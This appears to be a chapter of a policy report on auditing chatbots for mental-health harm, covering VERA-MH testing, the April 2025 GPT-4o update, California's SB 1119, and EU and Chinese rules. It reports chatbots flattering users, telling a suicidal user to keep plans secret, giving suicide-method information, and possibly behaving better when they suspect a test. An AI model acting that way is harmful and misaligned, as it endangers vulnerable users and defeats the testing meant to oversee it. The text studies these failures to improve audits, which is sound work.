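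## Auditing chatbots before release

Population studies can measure harm only after a chatbot has reached many people. A pre-release audit systematically examines a chatbot and its safeguards before the public can use it. Auditors can hold thousands of conversations with the chatbot, including some that would be too dangerous to try on real people, and they don't depend on anyone noticing or reporting an injury. But they mostly learn how the chatbot behaves, and have to infer how that behaviour would affect its users.

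### Four kinds of examination

People use "audit" to mean several different things. The table shows what each could find and miss if a company were about to release a companion chatbot for teenagers.

| | What the examiners do | A problem they could find | A problem they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Send messages to the underlying model and grade its replies | It tells a suicidal user to keep the plan secret | The app's memory brings up the same dark subject every evening |
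| Product audit | Use the finished app as a teenager would, including its age check and alerts | A 12-year-old gets in by typing a false birth year | Nobody at the company reads the alerts |
| Compliance audit | Compare the company's records and procedures with a law or standard | No staff are on duty to read alerts at night | The company follows every rule, but its users still become lonelier |
| Trial with people | Give the chatbot to volunteers and measure how they change | Volunteers see less of their friends after a month | A severe injury to one user in 10,000 |

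### Choosing the harms and the users

VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Staff at Spring Health, an American mental healthcare company, developed it with clinicians and suicide prevention experts, and anyone can use the code. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) leaves psychosis and harm to others for possible later versions. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the current version and argue that a narrow test sets clearer expectations than a general mental health score. But a good result on suicide is no evidence of how the chatbot handles delusions or a user's growing dependence on it.

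The test uses 100 invented users, or personas. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk and 30 at low risk. The other ten are at no risk and serve as a control group, because without them a chatbot that referred every user to a crisis hotline would look safe. The personas also differ in age, gender, money worries, isolation and how openly they talk about suicide.

An AI model plays each persona in two conversations with the chatbot, each up to 30 turns long. The conversations are new every time, so a company can't simply train its chatbot on the transcripts. At first, the simulated users wrote long, grammatical paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the model to match each persona's writing style and to end the conversation if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer. Many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration.

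### Grading the conversations

A second AI model, the judge, grades each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot notices a possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, responds supportively, and stays within the proper limits of an AI. For each point that applies, the judge rates the chatbot's conduct as best practice, flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, or having high potential for harm.

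The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. On each point, it checks for the most serious failures first. When it finds a failure, it records the rating and moves on to the next point. Developers can therefore see which failure led to a bad rating, but there may be others on the same point that the judge did not check for.

Two judges grading 200 conversations on five criteria produce 2,000 ratings. Belli and colleagues summarise these as 20 percentages, one for each combination of criterion and rating. They don't combine the percentages into a single score, partly because companies might then optimise for the score instead of safety, and they don't set a pass mark.

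An audit needs a pass threshold because somebody has to decide whether to release the chatbot. For example, a company could require that no more than 1% of relevant conversations have high potential for harm in how the chatbot guides users to human help. The company should set the threshold before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the chatbot already meets.

### Whether the graders agree

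A score from an AI judge means little if experts can't agree on what a safe reply is. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) measured expert agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, using an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten personas. They simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six graded each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot it involved. All three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, or 75%.

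Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers used a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

With three clinicians, there are three pairs to compare for each rating, or 1,350 in total. The clinicians disagreed in 229 pairs (16.96%). If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed in about 72.2% of pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 16.96/72.2, or 0.77. That is above Bentley and colleagues' minimum of 0.70 but below the minimum of 0.80 used in the study of AI incidents involving children.

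Overall, the AI judges agreed with the majority of clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.77 to 0.82 depending on the model. But the judges missed some of the most serious failures. When the clinicians saw high potential for harm, the judges gave the same rating only 77% to 85% of the time.

When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The rubric makes such splits more likely, because a single different answer can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

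The ratings still revealed a fault that harm reports would probably never show. In half of the 90 conversations, according to the main AI judge, the chatbots failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger, and in two they gave information about suicide methods. Few users would complain that a chatbot didn't ask about their safety, though some might complain about being told how to die.

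All the researchers work for Spring Health and own shares in it, and all six clinicians were its employees. Clinicians with the same employer and training may agree more than others would. But the code, transcripts and ratings are public, so outsiders can repeat the grading with their own clinicians.

### What a clean result would mean

A chatbot that gets through all 200 conversations without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate of 1.5%, because a chatbot with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 200. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. At a failure rate of 1.5%, a chatbot would handle about 18,000 of them badly each week.

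Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one chatbot at around $220, so the 150 runs needed would cost about $33,000, which is very little for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

But those runs would use the same 100 personas 300 times each. They would measure very precisely how the chatbot treats those personas, but not how it treats kinds of people the personas don't represent. The judge would also keep missing some failures, however many conversations it read.

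### Inspecting safeguards and procedures

VERA-MH assesses only the text a model produces. It doesn't assess pop-ups, timers or referrals to human staff, so a chatbot could do badly on the test even though its app shows a hotline number at the right moment, or do well even though the app's other safeguards fail. In the study of incidents involving children, the main failure was usually something other than the model's own behaviour.

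A product audit would test the whole path from a message to a human response. An auditor could type a suicidal message into a test account and measure how long staff take to read it. Such a check might have exposed ChatGPT's false promise to Allan Brooks of an internal review. The auditor could also get an account banned and see whether they can open a second one, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

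Auditors can also ask for company records that show how many alerts each reviewer handles, who can stop a release, and what happened the last time a tester objected to one.

Some safeguards need their own reliability test. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that is separate from the AI therapy tool it checks. It searches whole conversations for eight kinds of risky behaviour by the user or the AI. On 100 conversations written by clinicians, it was more than 90% accurate for every kind, but it caught between 55% and 100% of actual cases, depending on the kind.

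A monitor can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the conversations that contain a given behaviour, because most conversations don't contain it. If 11 out of 100 conversations contain the behaviour and the monitor catches six, it has missed nearly half. But if it raises no false alarms, it has still classified 95 of the 100 correctly. An auditor should therefore ask what share of dangerous conversations a safeguard catches, not only how accurate it is overall.

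The last steps of an audit are to publish the result and to test again whenever the chatbot changes. A company can run many tests and still release a bad update, as happened with GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April 2025, and at greater length three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

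The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares users of a new version with users of the old one, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* had appeared in 2023.

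The company therefore had to decide whether to trust the good numbers or a few experts' unease. It released the update, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the flattering model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the flattering model for three or four days.

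OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but had combined badly. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is a reason to audit the changes together, even if each has already passed on its own.

More testing of the same kind would not have helped. The A/B test in effect measured whether people liked the new model, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that people like flattery even though it makes them less willing to apologise. A trial that measured willingness to apologise might have produced the opposite result. The experts came closest to identifying the problem, but nobody had decided beforehand how much their doubts should count. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good.

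Feedback after release worked very well here because the flattery was blatant, it appeared for everyone within two days, and users could compare it with the previous week's ChatGPT. They would have had no such comparison if the model had become slightly more flattering each month.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the version OpenAI restored mishandled most difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This fault was more dangerous than the sudden change in manner that user feedback had exposed over a weekend, and it had been there all along, but no wave of complaints made OpenAI withdraw the version within days. It took a test to expose the fault, which is visible in OpenAI's structured tests.

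### What a test can't simulate

Auditors can test only the uses they think of. In its second account, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Auditors in early 2024 might have concentrated on wrong facts and dangerous instructions, and done little to test advice about break-ups.

Simulated users also differ from real ones. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study gave the simulated users a median of four out of five for realism as people with mental health problems, but three for how they communicated. The researchers had told the model how openly each persona should talk about suicide, and the clinicians' ratings matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. The test may therefore include fewer personas who only hint at suicide than its designers intended, and such people are the hardest to detect.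 All ten personas in the study were adults. The current 100 personas mainly reflect American users and values, and the test exists only in English.

Harm that develops slowly is even harder to detect in an audit. Each VERA-MH conversation is short and begins with no memory of the last one, while a relationship with a companion chatbot can go on for months. Auditors could simulate a hundred evenings of conversation with the memory switched on to learn whether the chatbot's replies become more possessive or flattering over time. But the simulation wouldn't show whether a real teenager would lose sleep or neglect friends.

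Only a trial with people can measure those effects. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. At that pace, it could not have run a six-month trial before each update, but it could have tested each one for flattery.

Some recent models also often consider that they may be under test, so they may behave better in an audit than in ordinary use.

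### Who does the auditing

A company can make its chatbot look safer than it is, even on a good test. Belli and colleagues warn that a company could run VERA-MH several times and publish the best result, or train a model to handle the 100 public personas. They point out that reported results could be inflated in these ways unless someone independent verifies the version and settings.

Outsiders can run VERA-MH on any model that is available to software developers and publish what they find without asking permission. But they usually can't do this before release, and they can't see a company's alerts, staffing or internal test results. Seeing those requires the company's agreement, which usually comes with conditions on what they may publish.

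In October 2026 Anthropic described a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI described its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

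Both arrangements give outsiders information that no researcher could get by talking to a chatbot. The right to ask for a delay weakens a pre-release audit, because millions of people could start using a model before they can read about its faults. Redactions are easier to defend if readers can see where they are and the evaluator can object publicly when a redaction hides an important finding.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. These organisations are known mainly for studying whether AI systems could deceive people or act dangerously on their own. Auditing a chatbot's effects on lonely teenagers would require giving psychologists and psychiatrists the same access.

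### California's SB 1119

California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, makes some of this compulsory for chatbots that children use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on protecting children online, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). China requires safety assessments for some chatbots, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

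The law covers companion chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, gives the legal definition: an AI system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. This is broad enough that it could include a general assistant. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which sets these dates:

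- From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
- By 1 January 2028, the state's Attorney General must open a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots.
- By 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, the company must have an independent child-safety audit. It must repeat the audit every two years.
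- Until 1 January 2032, companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audits.

A company that bars children does not need the risk assessment or the audit, but it must check users' ages and explain publicly how.

The risk assessment must summarise how the company evaluated each type of harm and which public tests it consulted. A company that relied only on public tests, such as VERA-MH, must justify that choice. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable, which leaves out harms such as a child becoming slightly lonelier.

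Other parts of the law deal with slow harm more directly. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or discouraging them from taking breaks. By default, a child can use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. A regulator can enforce them without first proving how much harm longer use does.

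### What the California audits will cover

In these compliance audits, the auditor reports on whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and describes the safeguards and how they were tested. The law does not expressly require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. For chatbots already on sale in 2029, the first audit will come long after release.

An update needs its own audit only if the company's risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, so the rule works only for problems the company has already noticed. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 might not have required an audit. OpenAI's test results looked good, but the tests did not measure sycophancy, so a risk assessment based on them could easily have found no added risk.

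A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may do this work from 2029. They must not have an interest in a company they audit that would impair their judgement, audit systems they helped build, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must list anything they could not examine. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits.

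An auditor who finishes an audit in 2028, before the state's register of auditors opens, might have to meet only SB 1119's general requirement to be independent. SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit rules, and the one that applies alongside AB 1405 leaves the detailed rules on independence to AB 1405, which imposes them on registered auditors. The state has until 1 January 2029 to open the register, the same day the first audits are due.

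The public will see little of the results. The company must send the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit, and post a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can demand the full report if there is cause, but the company may first redact trade secrets and private information. The Attorney General can use the report in enforcement but must keep it confidential.

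The June draft that the Assembly committee analysed was much more open. It would have required annual audits, sent every report to the Attorney General, and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The Attorney General would have published a yearly report on the audits. Lawmakers removed all of this before the final vote. Confidentiality protects companies' trade secrets and may make their staff more candid with auditors, but it prevents researchers from comparing companies or checking whether good audit results predict less harm.

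Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm because a company lacked the required safeguards can also sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Earlier versions of the bill, also reproduced by CalMatters (2026), would have allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, but the final law does neither.

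### The argument over SB 1119

In *A Victory for Children*, Senator Steve Padilla's office called the bill the most comprehensive protection in the country for children who use chatbots. Groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction told the Assembly committee that it was essential. Others, including Children Now and Encode, supported it but wanted it stronger.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, arguing that its requirements were too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill overlapped with SB 243, the state's earlier law on companion chatbots. The American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

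The final law partly addresses these objections. It deletes SB 243's separate duties towards users known to be minors, halves the frequency of the audits and exempts smaller companies from them until 2032. Cost is a weak objection to testing itself, since one VERA-MH test costs about as much as a pair of running shoes. It is a stronger objection to compliance audits, which require outside professionals to spend weeks reading documents and interviewing staff.

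But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a chatbot is. A companion app with two million teenage users and $50 million in revenue would have to assess its own risks from July 2027, and no independent auditor would have to check that assessment until 2032.

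## Holding companies accountable according to use

Lawmakers could tie a company's obligations to how much people use its chatbot, instead of exempting companies by revenue as SB 1119 does. *Usage-based accountability* describes duties, disclosures and payments that grow with use. These obligations don't depend on anyone reporting a harm or naming a victim, so they could cover diffuse harm.

### The argument for it

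The argument has three premises:

1. A chatbot that does a little harm on average does a lot in total if enough people use it.
2. The company knows how much people use its chatbot, and makes money from that use.
3. Anyone who knowingly profits from a risky activity should do more to prevent the harm, or to pay for it, as the activity grows. This holds even if nobody can tell which people were harmed.

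If all three are true, a company's duties should grow with use.

Multiplying a small average harm by a large number of users gives a large total only if the average is above zero, and for many outcomes nobody knows whether it is. Kirk and colleagues, for example, found no effect of a warm chatbot on emotional health after a month. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that even low rates become substantial at scale, but they cite OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations, which doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made worse.

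Some people also object to adding up trivial harms. If a million people each lose a minute's sleep, they lose almost two years of sleep in total, but this is not comparable to a death. The objection is weaker when a small average change pushes some people over a threshold, such as the point of needing treatment for depression.

Total harm may not grow in proportion to use. It can grow faster. For example, when an AI suggests the same plot to every writer, repetition among their stories grows faster than the number of writers using it. But harm would grow more slowly than use if the most vulnerable people were the first to adopt companion chatbots, because the next million users would add less harm than the first million did.

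Companies know how much people use their products but much less about the harm those products cause. Use increasingly earns them money, even from people who pay nothing. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users of ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in August 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

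But heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and told the court it could not generate enough cash to continue in its present form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The argument is stronger if it rests on control instead of profit, because a company that loses money on every user still designed the product and is the only one that can change the default model.

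### Whether benefits cancel out the harm

The most serious objection is that benefits grow with use too. Suppose a chatbot produces $100 of benefit and $5 of harm per user each year. Every new user then leaves society $95 a year better off, so a rule that discourages growth looks like a mistake.

This would be a good argument against banning the chatbot, but for a duty to take precautions, the question is whether a particular precaution prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million to develop and prevents ten cents of harm per user per year. With a million users, it prevents $100,000 of harm a year, so it would take 20 years to cover its cost. With 100 million users, it prevents $10 million a year. The safeguard is worth building at the larger scale whether the chatbot benefits each user by $1 or $1,000.

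The objection does hold for precautions that make the chatbot less useful. If the same safeguard also stops the chatbot from discussing grief, and this costs users an average of 12 cents each, the safeguard does more harm than good however many people use the chatbot. A company with more users should therefore spend more on finding good safeguards, but shouldn't necessarily restrict its chatbot more.

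The benefits of chatbots also don't determine who should pay for the harm. A company already collects part of the benefit through subscriptions and advertising, but it pays for harm only when someone forces it to. The people harmed are often not the ones who benefit.

The law already imposes duties that don't depend on an identifiable victim. Police fine drivers for speeding whether or not they hit anyone, and environmental regulators limit a factory's emissions without identifying whose asthma the emissions worsened.

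### Europe's threshold of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already applies its strictest rules only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category that had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users.

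The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties have not yet taken effect. OpenAI will then have to:

- assess systemic risks every year, and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them;
- take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds;
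- undergo an independent audit every year and set up a separate compliance department;
- give approved researchers access to data;
- publish a searchable record of its advertisements.

European law requires OpenAI to assess risks that include negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. This duty applies even if nobody has complained or proved an injury, so the law already partly reflects the case for usage-based duties. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue.

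The rule on new functions may be the most useful for chatbots. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that generative AI changes quickly through updates and that companies have little guidance on assessing it. But OpenAI will be the first to judge which updates could have a critical impact, so the rule has the same weakness as SB 1119's rule on auditing updates.

Researchers with access to OpenAI's data could answer some questions that the company's published figures leave open. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two routes to such access. Through one of them, vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and check whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. They could ask, for example, whether the same users show signs of suicidal planning week after week.

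Other researchers can use the data that is publicly accessible on the service. This works well for social media, where posts are public, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. Even vetted researchers may struggle to get data. The DSA protects confidentiality and trade secrets, and PPC Land reports that applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator received by the end of 2025.

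Enforcement is slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. At that pace, the first fine for a poor assessment of ChatGPT would come around August 2028, after OpenAI had replaced its current models, probably several times.

Compliance is also expensive. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which supported designating ChatGPT, cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for a single large platform. At the higher figure, a service with 185 million European users would spend about €1.40 per user, one with 45 million about €5.80, and an app with 100,000 users €2,600. This is a good reason to exempt small companies from some of the duties, but not all of them.

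The threshold is a crude way to make duties grow with use. A service with 44 million users has none of the extra duties, while one with 46 million has nearly the same duties as Google Search, which has 364 million.

### Whether the rules cover conversation

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine partly because it can search the web. Its legal status as a search engine is clearer than its status as a conversation partner. For example, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the rules should apply if a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but may not apply if the user then talks to ChatGPT about whom to vote for.

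This matters for the harms that reports miss, because a teenager who talks to ChatGPT every night about feeling worthless may never trigger a web search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT uses its search function for only 46% of queries.

Before the ChatGPT designation, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*). An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* had also objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

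The rules might still apply to conversations in two ways. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could arguably count as one. The Commission's investigative powers also cover related systems. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which suggests it might make a similar distinction here. This will remain uncertain until the Commission publishes guidance or brings a case.

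Lorente and Gardhouse propose treating ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. They argue that even without a live search, it answers the same kinds of questions as a search engine, using its training. They also argue that it resembles a platform because users can build and share custom chatbots. However, platforms are generally not liable for content their users upload, a protection known as "safe harbour". Stan points out that applying safe harbour to a chatbot would imply that its replies are somebody else's content. A company could then try to use the platform label as a defence when a family sues.

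A companion chatbot that doesn't search the web or publish its users' content might fit neither category, so it could stay outside the DSA's strictest rules no matter how many people used it.

### China's lower thresholds

China regulates AI companionship directly through its Interim Measures for AI "human-like interaction" services, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI that imitates a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a company must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch, after significant changes caused by new technology, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

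The monthly threshold is 450 times lower than the EU's, although the country has about three times as many people. Companies must also assess an app's risks before launch, before it has any users.

The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, as well as how the company identifies people in extreme distress and handles complaints. With these figures, a Chinese official could spot a small app that keeps its users talking for four hours a day. The rules also prohibit companies from flattering users excessively, encouraging emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships. When a user shows signs of dependence, the company must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

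The Measures' own fines are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. The power to suspend the service is a much bigger threat to a large company. The regulator reviews the assessments each year, but nothing in the summary by Latham & Watkins suggests that the public will see them. The rules also forbid various kinds of political content, so the oversight that protects lonely users also gives the state more control over what chatbots can discuss.

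China's rules have the opposite gap to Europe's. The Measures exclude question-and-answer services and work assistants that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction. But people can become attached to a general assistant not designed for companionship. Zhao and colleagues also found signs of increased loneliness among people who mostly used AI for practical tasks.

### What user counts miss

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that American state attorneys general put Character.AI's monthly users at more than 20 million. Even if all of them had lived in the EU, that would have been less than half the European threshold.

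An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can affect a comparison between companies. One company runs a general assistant that people mostly use for a few minutes at a time. Another runs a companion app whose users are often isolated or ill and talk to it for hours. Suppose that only at-risk users suffer severe harm, and that each product severely harms one in 500 of its at-risk users each year.

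| | General assistant | Companion app | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 50 million | 90,000 | 556 to 1 |
| Average use per day | 10 minutes | 3 hours | |
| Total hours per day | 8.3 million | 270,000 | 31 to 1 |
| At-risk users | 500,000 (1%) | 36,000 (40%) | 14 to 1 |
| Severe harms per year | 1,000 | 72 | 14 to 1 |

The assistant has 556 times as many users as the app but causes only 14 times as much harm, so user numbers exaggerate the difference between them. The app would fall below both the European threshold and China's threshold for monthly users. Comparing hours of use gives a ratio closer to 14, and comparing the number of at-risk users gives exactly 14, because the example assumes that all the harm falls on them.

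The assistant still causes far more harm in total, so regulators are right to give large products priority. But the companion app harms one user in 1,250, compared with one in 50,000 for the assistant, and rules based only on size will miss the most dangerous small products. A parent choosing an app for a child needs to know the harm per user, while an official deciding how many counsellors to hire needs the total.

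Companies can easily record *hours* of use, though they would need to exclude time when the app is open but unused. A duty that grew with hours would also give companies a reason not to prolong conversations. But hours are a crude measure of dose because they don't show what people use the chatbot for. Counting only personal conversations would help, but software would have to classify what everyone talks about.

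*At-risk users* are closer to what matters but much harder to count. Fraser and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on a person's situation, such as isolation or a crisis, and isn't a fixed property of certain groups. Someone who was fine in March may be at risk in April after a divorce. Requiring a company to count such users would also give it an incentive not to look for them, or to ban them, including those the chatbot helps. An independent survey of a random sample of users would avoid some of these problems.

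A sensible rule could have several triggers, so that it would cover a product with few users if they spent a lot of time on it or if many of them were children. Simple duties, such as recording hours of use and testing how the chatbot replies to suicidal users, could apply from the day a product launches.

A company might also split a product into many small apps to stay below a threshold, or thousands of separate developers might build companions on one model. Australia's online safety code avoids part of this problem by basing duties on a system's risk of producing harmful content instead of its size. It also covers the websites that distribute AI models. As Fraser and colleagues explain, these sites must require their customers to follow the code and must report to the regulator. The code has penalties of up to A$49.9 million, but it focuses more on harmful content than on unhealthy relationships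 with a chatbot.

### Usage figures as a denominator

Publishing figures on use would be valuable even if no other duty depended on them, because regulators need them as a denominator to interpret harm reports. The DSA requires search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports 11.2 million for ChatGPT search in October 2024. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, nearly 17 times as many.

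Suppose European complaints about ChatGPT had risen tenfold over those two years. A newspaper could truthfully report a dramatic increase, even though complaints per search user would have fallen by about 40%.

But the European figures are a poor denominator for harm from conversations because they cover only search. That feature was new in October 2024, so part of the growth came from existing ChatGPT users who started searching. OpenAI also warns readers not to rely on the average for other purposes, and the Commission publishes companies' figures without endorsing how they calculated them.

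A count of users also doesn't show how unevenly they use a product, even alongside their average use. If 1,000 people use a chatbot for an average of 20 minutes a day, they might all use it for about 20 minutes, or 50 of them might use it for five hours and the other 950 for about five minutes. Anyone's sleep is likely to suffer only in the second case. Companies should therefore publish how many people fall into each band of daily use, broken down by age group, model version and broad purpose. Publishing these totals would reveal nothing about any individual as long as the groups were large enough.

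Companies may object that publishing such figures would help their competitors. They already announce user numbers when these are high, so the objection applies mainly to less flattering details. A regulator could also make the figures less useful to competitors by delaying publication by six months.

In the United States, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law that would require companies to assess their chatbots and publish information about them every month. Each state's attorney general would decide what information companies must publish, which could include hours of use. The bill is only a proposal, though many consumer and child-safety groups have endorsed it.

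### Why every claimant could lose

Duties and disclosures may prevent some harm, but they don't pay anyone for harm that has already happened. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. When the only evidence is a rise in risk, the chance that the product caused any one case is:

*chance of causation = extra risk / (1 + extra risk)*

If a chatbot raises the suicide rate among its users by 5%, it causes 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, of their suicides. In the example of 100 million users, that is 700 of 14,700 deaths. Even if every family sued, they would all lose, and the company would pay nothing.

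| Rise in risk | Chance that it caused a given case | Result on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | Every claimant loses |
| 50% | 33% | Every claimant loses |
| 100% | 50% | Every claimant narrowly loses |
| 110% | 52% | Every claimant wins |

The rule can also make a company pay too much. If the chatbot raised the risk by 110%, it would cause 15,400 deaths in addition to the 14,000 that would have happened anyway. All 29,400 families could win, and the company would pay for nearly twice as many deaths as it caused.

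Graham's figures for rofecoxib put the high dose above the 50% threshold and the low dose below it. The 3.7-fold risk at the high dose implies a 73% chance that the drug caused a user's harm, and the 1.5-fold risk at the low dose implies a 33% chance.

Claimants usually have evidence about their own case as well as the average. The probability of causation is much higher than 4.8% if a transcript shows the chatbot telling a user to hide his plans from his parents, and lower if the user only asked for recipes. So the problem is worst for slow, common harms that leave no incriminating message, which are also the ones that reports miss. The formula also assumes that the chatbot adds new cases and doesn't just bring forward deaths that would have happened later.

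A court could instead award every family 4.8% of full damages. The company would then pay the right total, since 4.8% of 14,700 is about 700. But the 700 families the chatbot harmed would get a small fraction of what they lost, and 14,000 others would get money for deaths it didn't cause. This approach would also require a reliable estimate of the 5%, which doesn't exist.

Four other approaches deal with different parts of the problem.

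| | What someone must prove | Status for chatbots in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | The company took too little care; a claimant seeking damages must also prove causation | Ordinary negligence law already applies; broader duties written for chatbots are proposals |
| Market-share liability | This type of product caused the injury, but not whose product it was | Courts have used it for drugs; no known use for chatbots |
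| Levy | Nothing about any individual injury | The EU charges a fee for supervision; a levy to pay for harm is only an idea |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the underlying law requires | Only an idea |

### A general duty of care

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Which precautions are reasonable already depends on scale. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under that test, skipping the $2 million safeguard could be acceptable for a company with a million users and negligent for one with 100 million.

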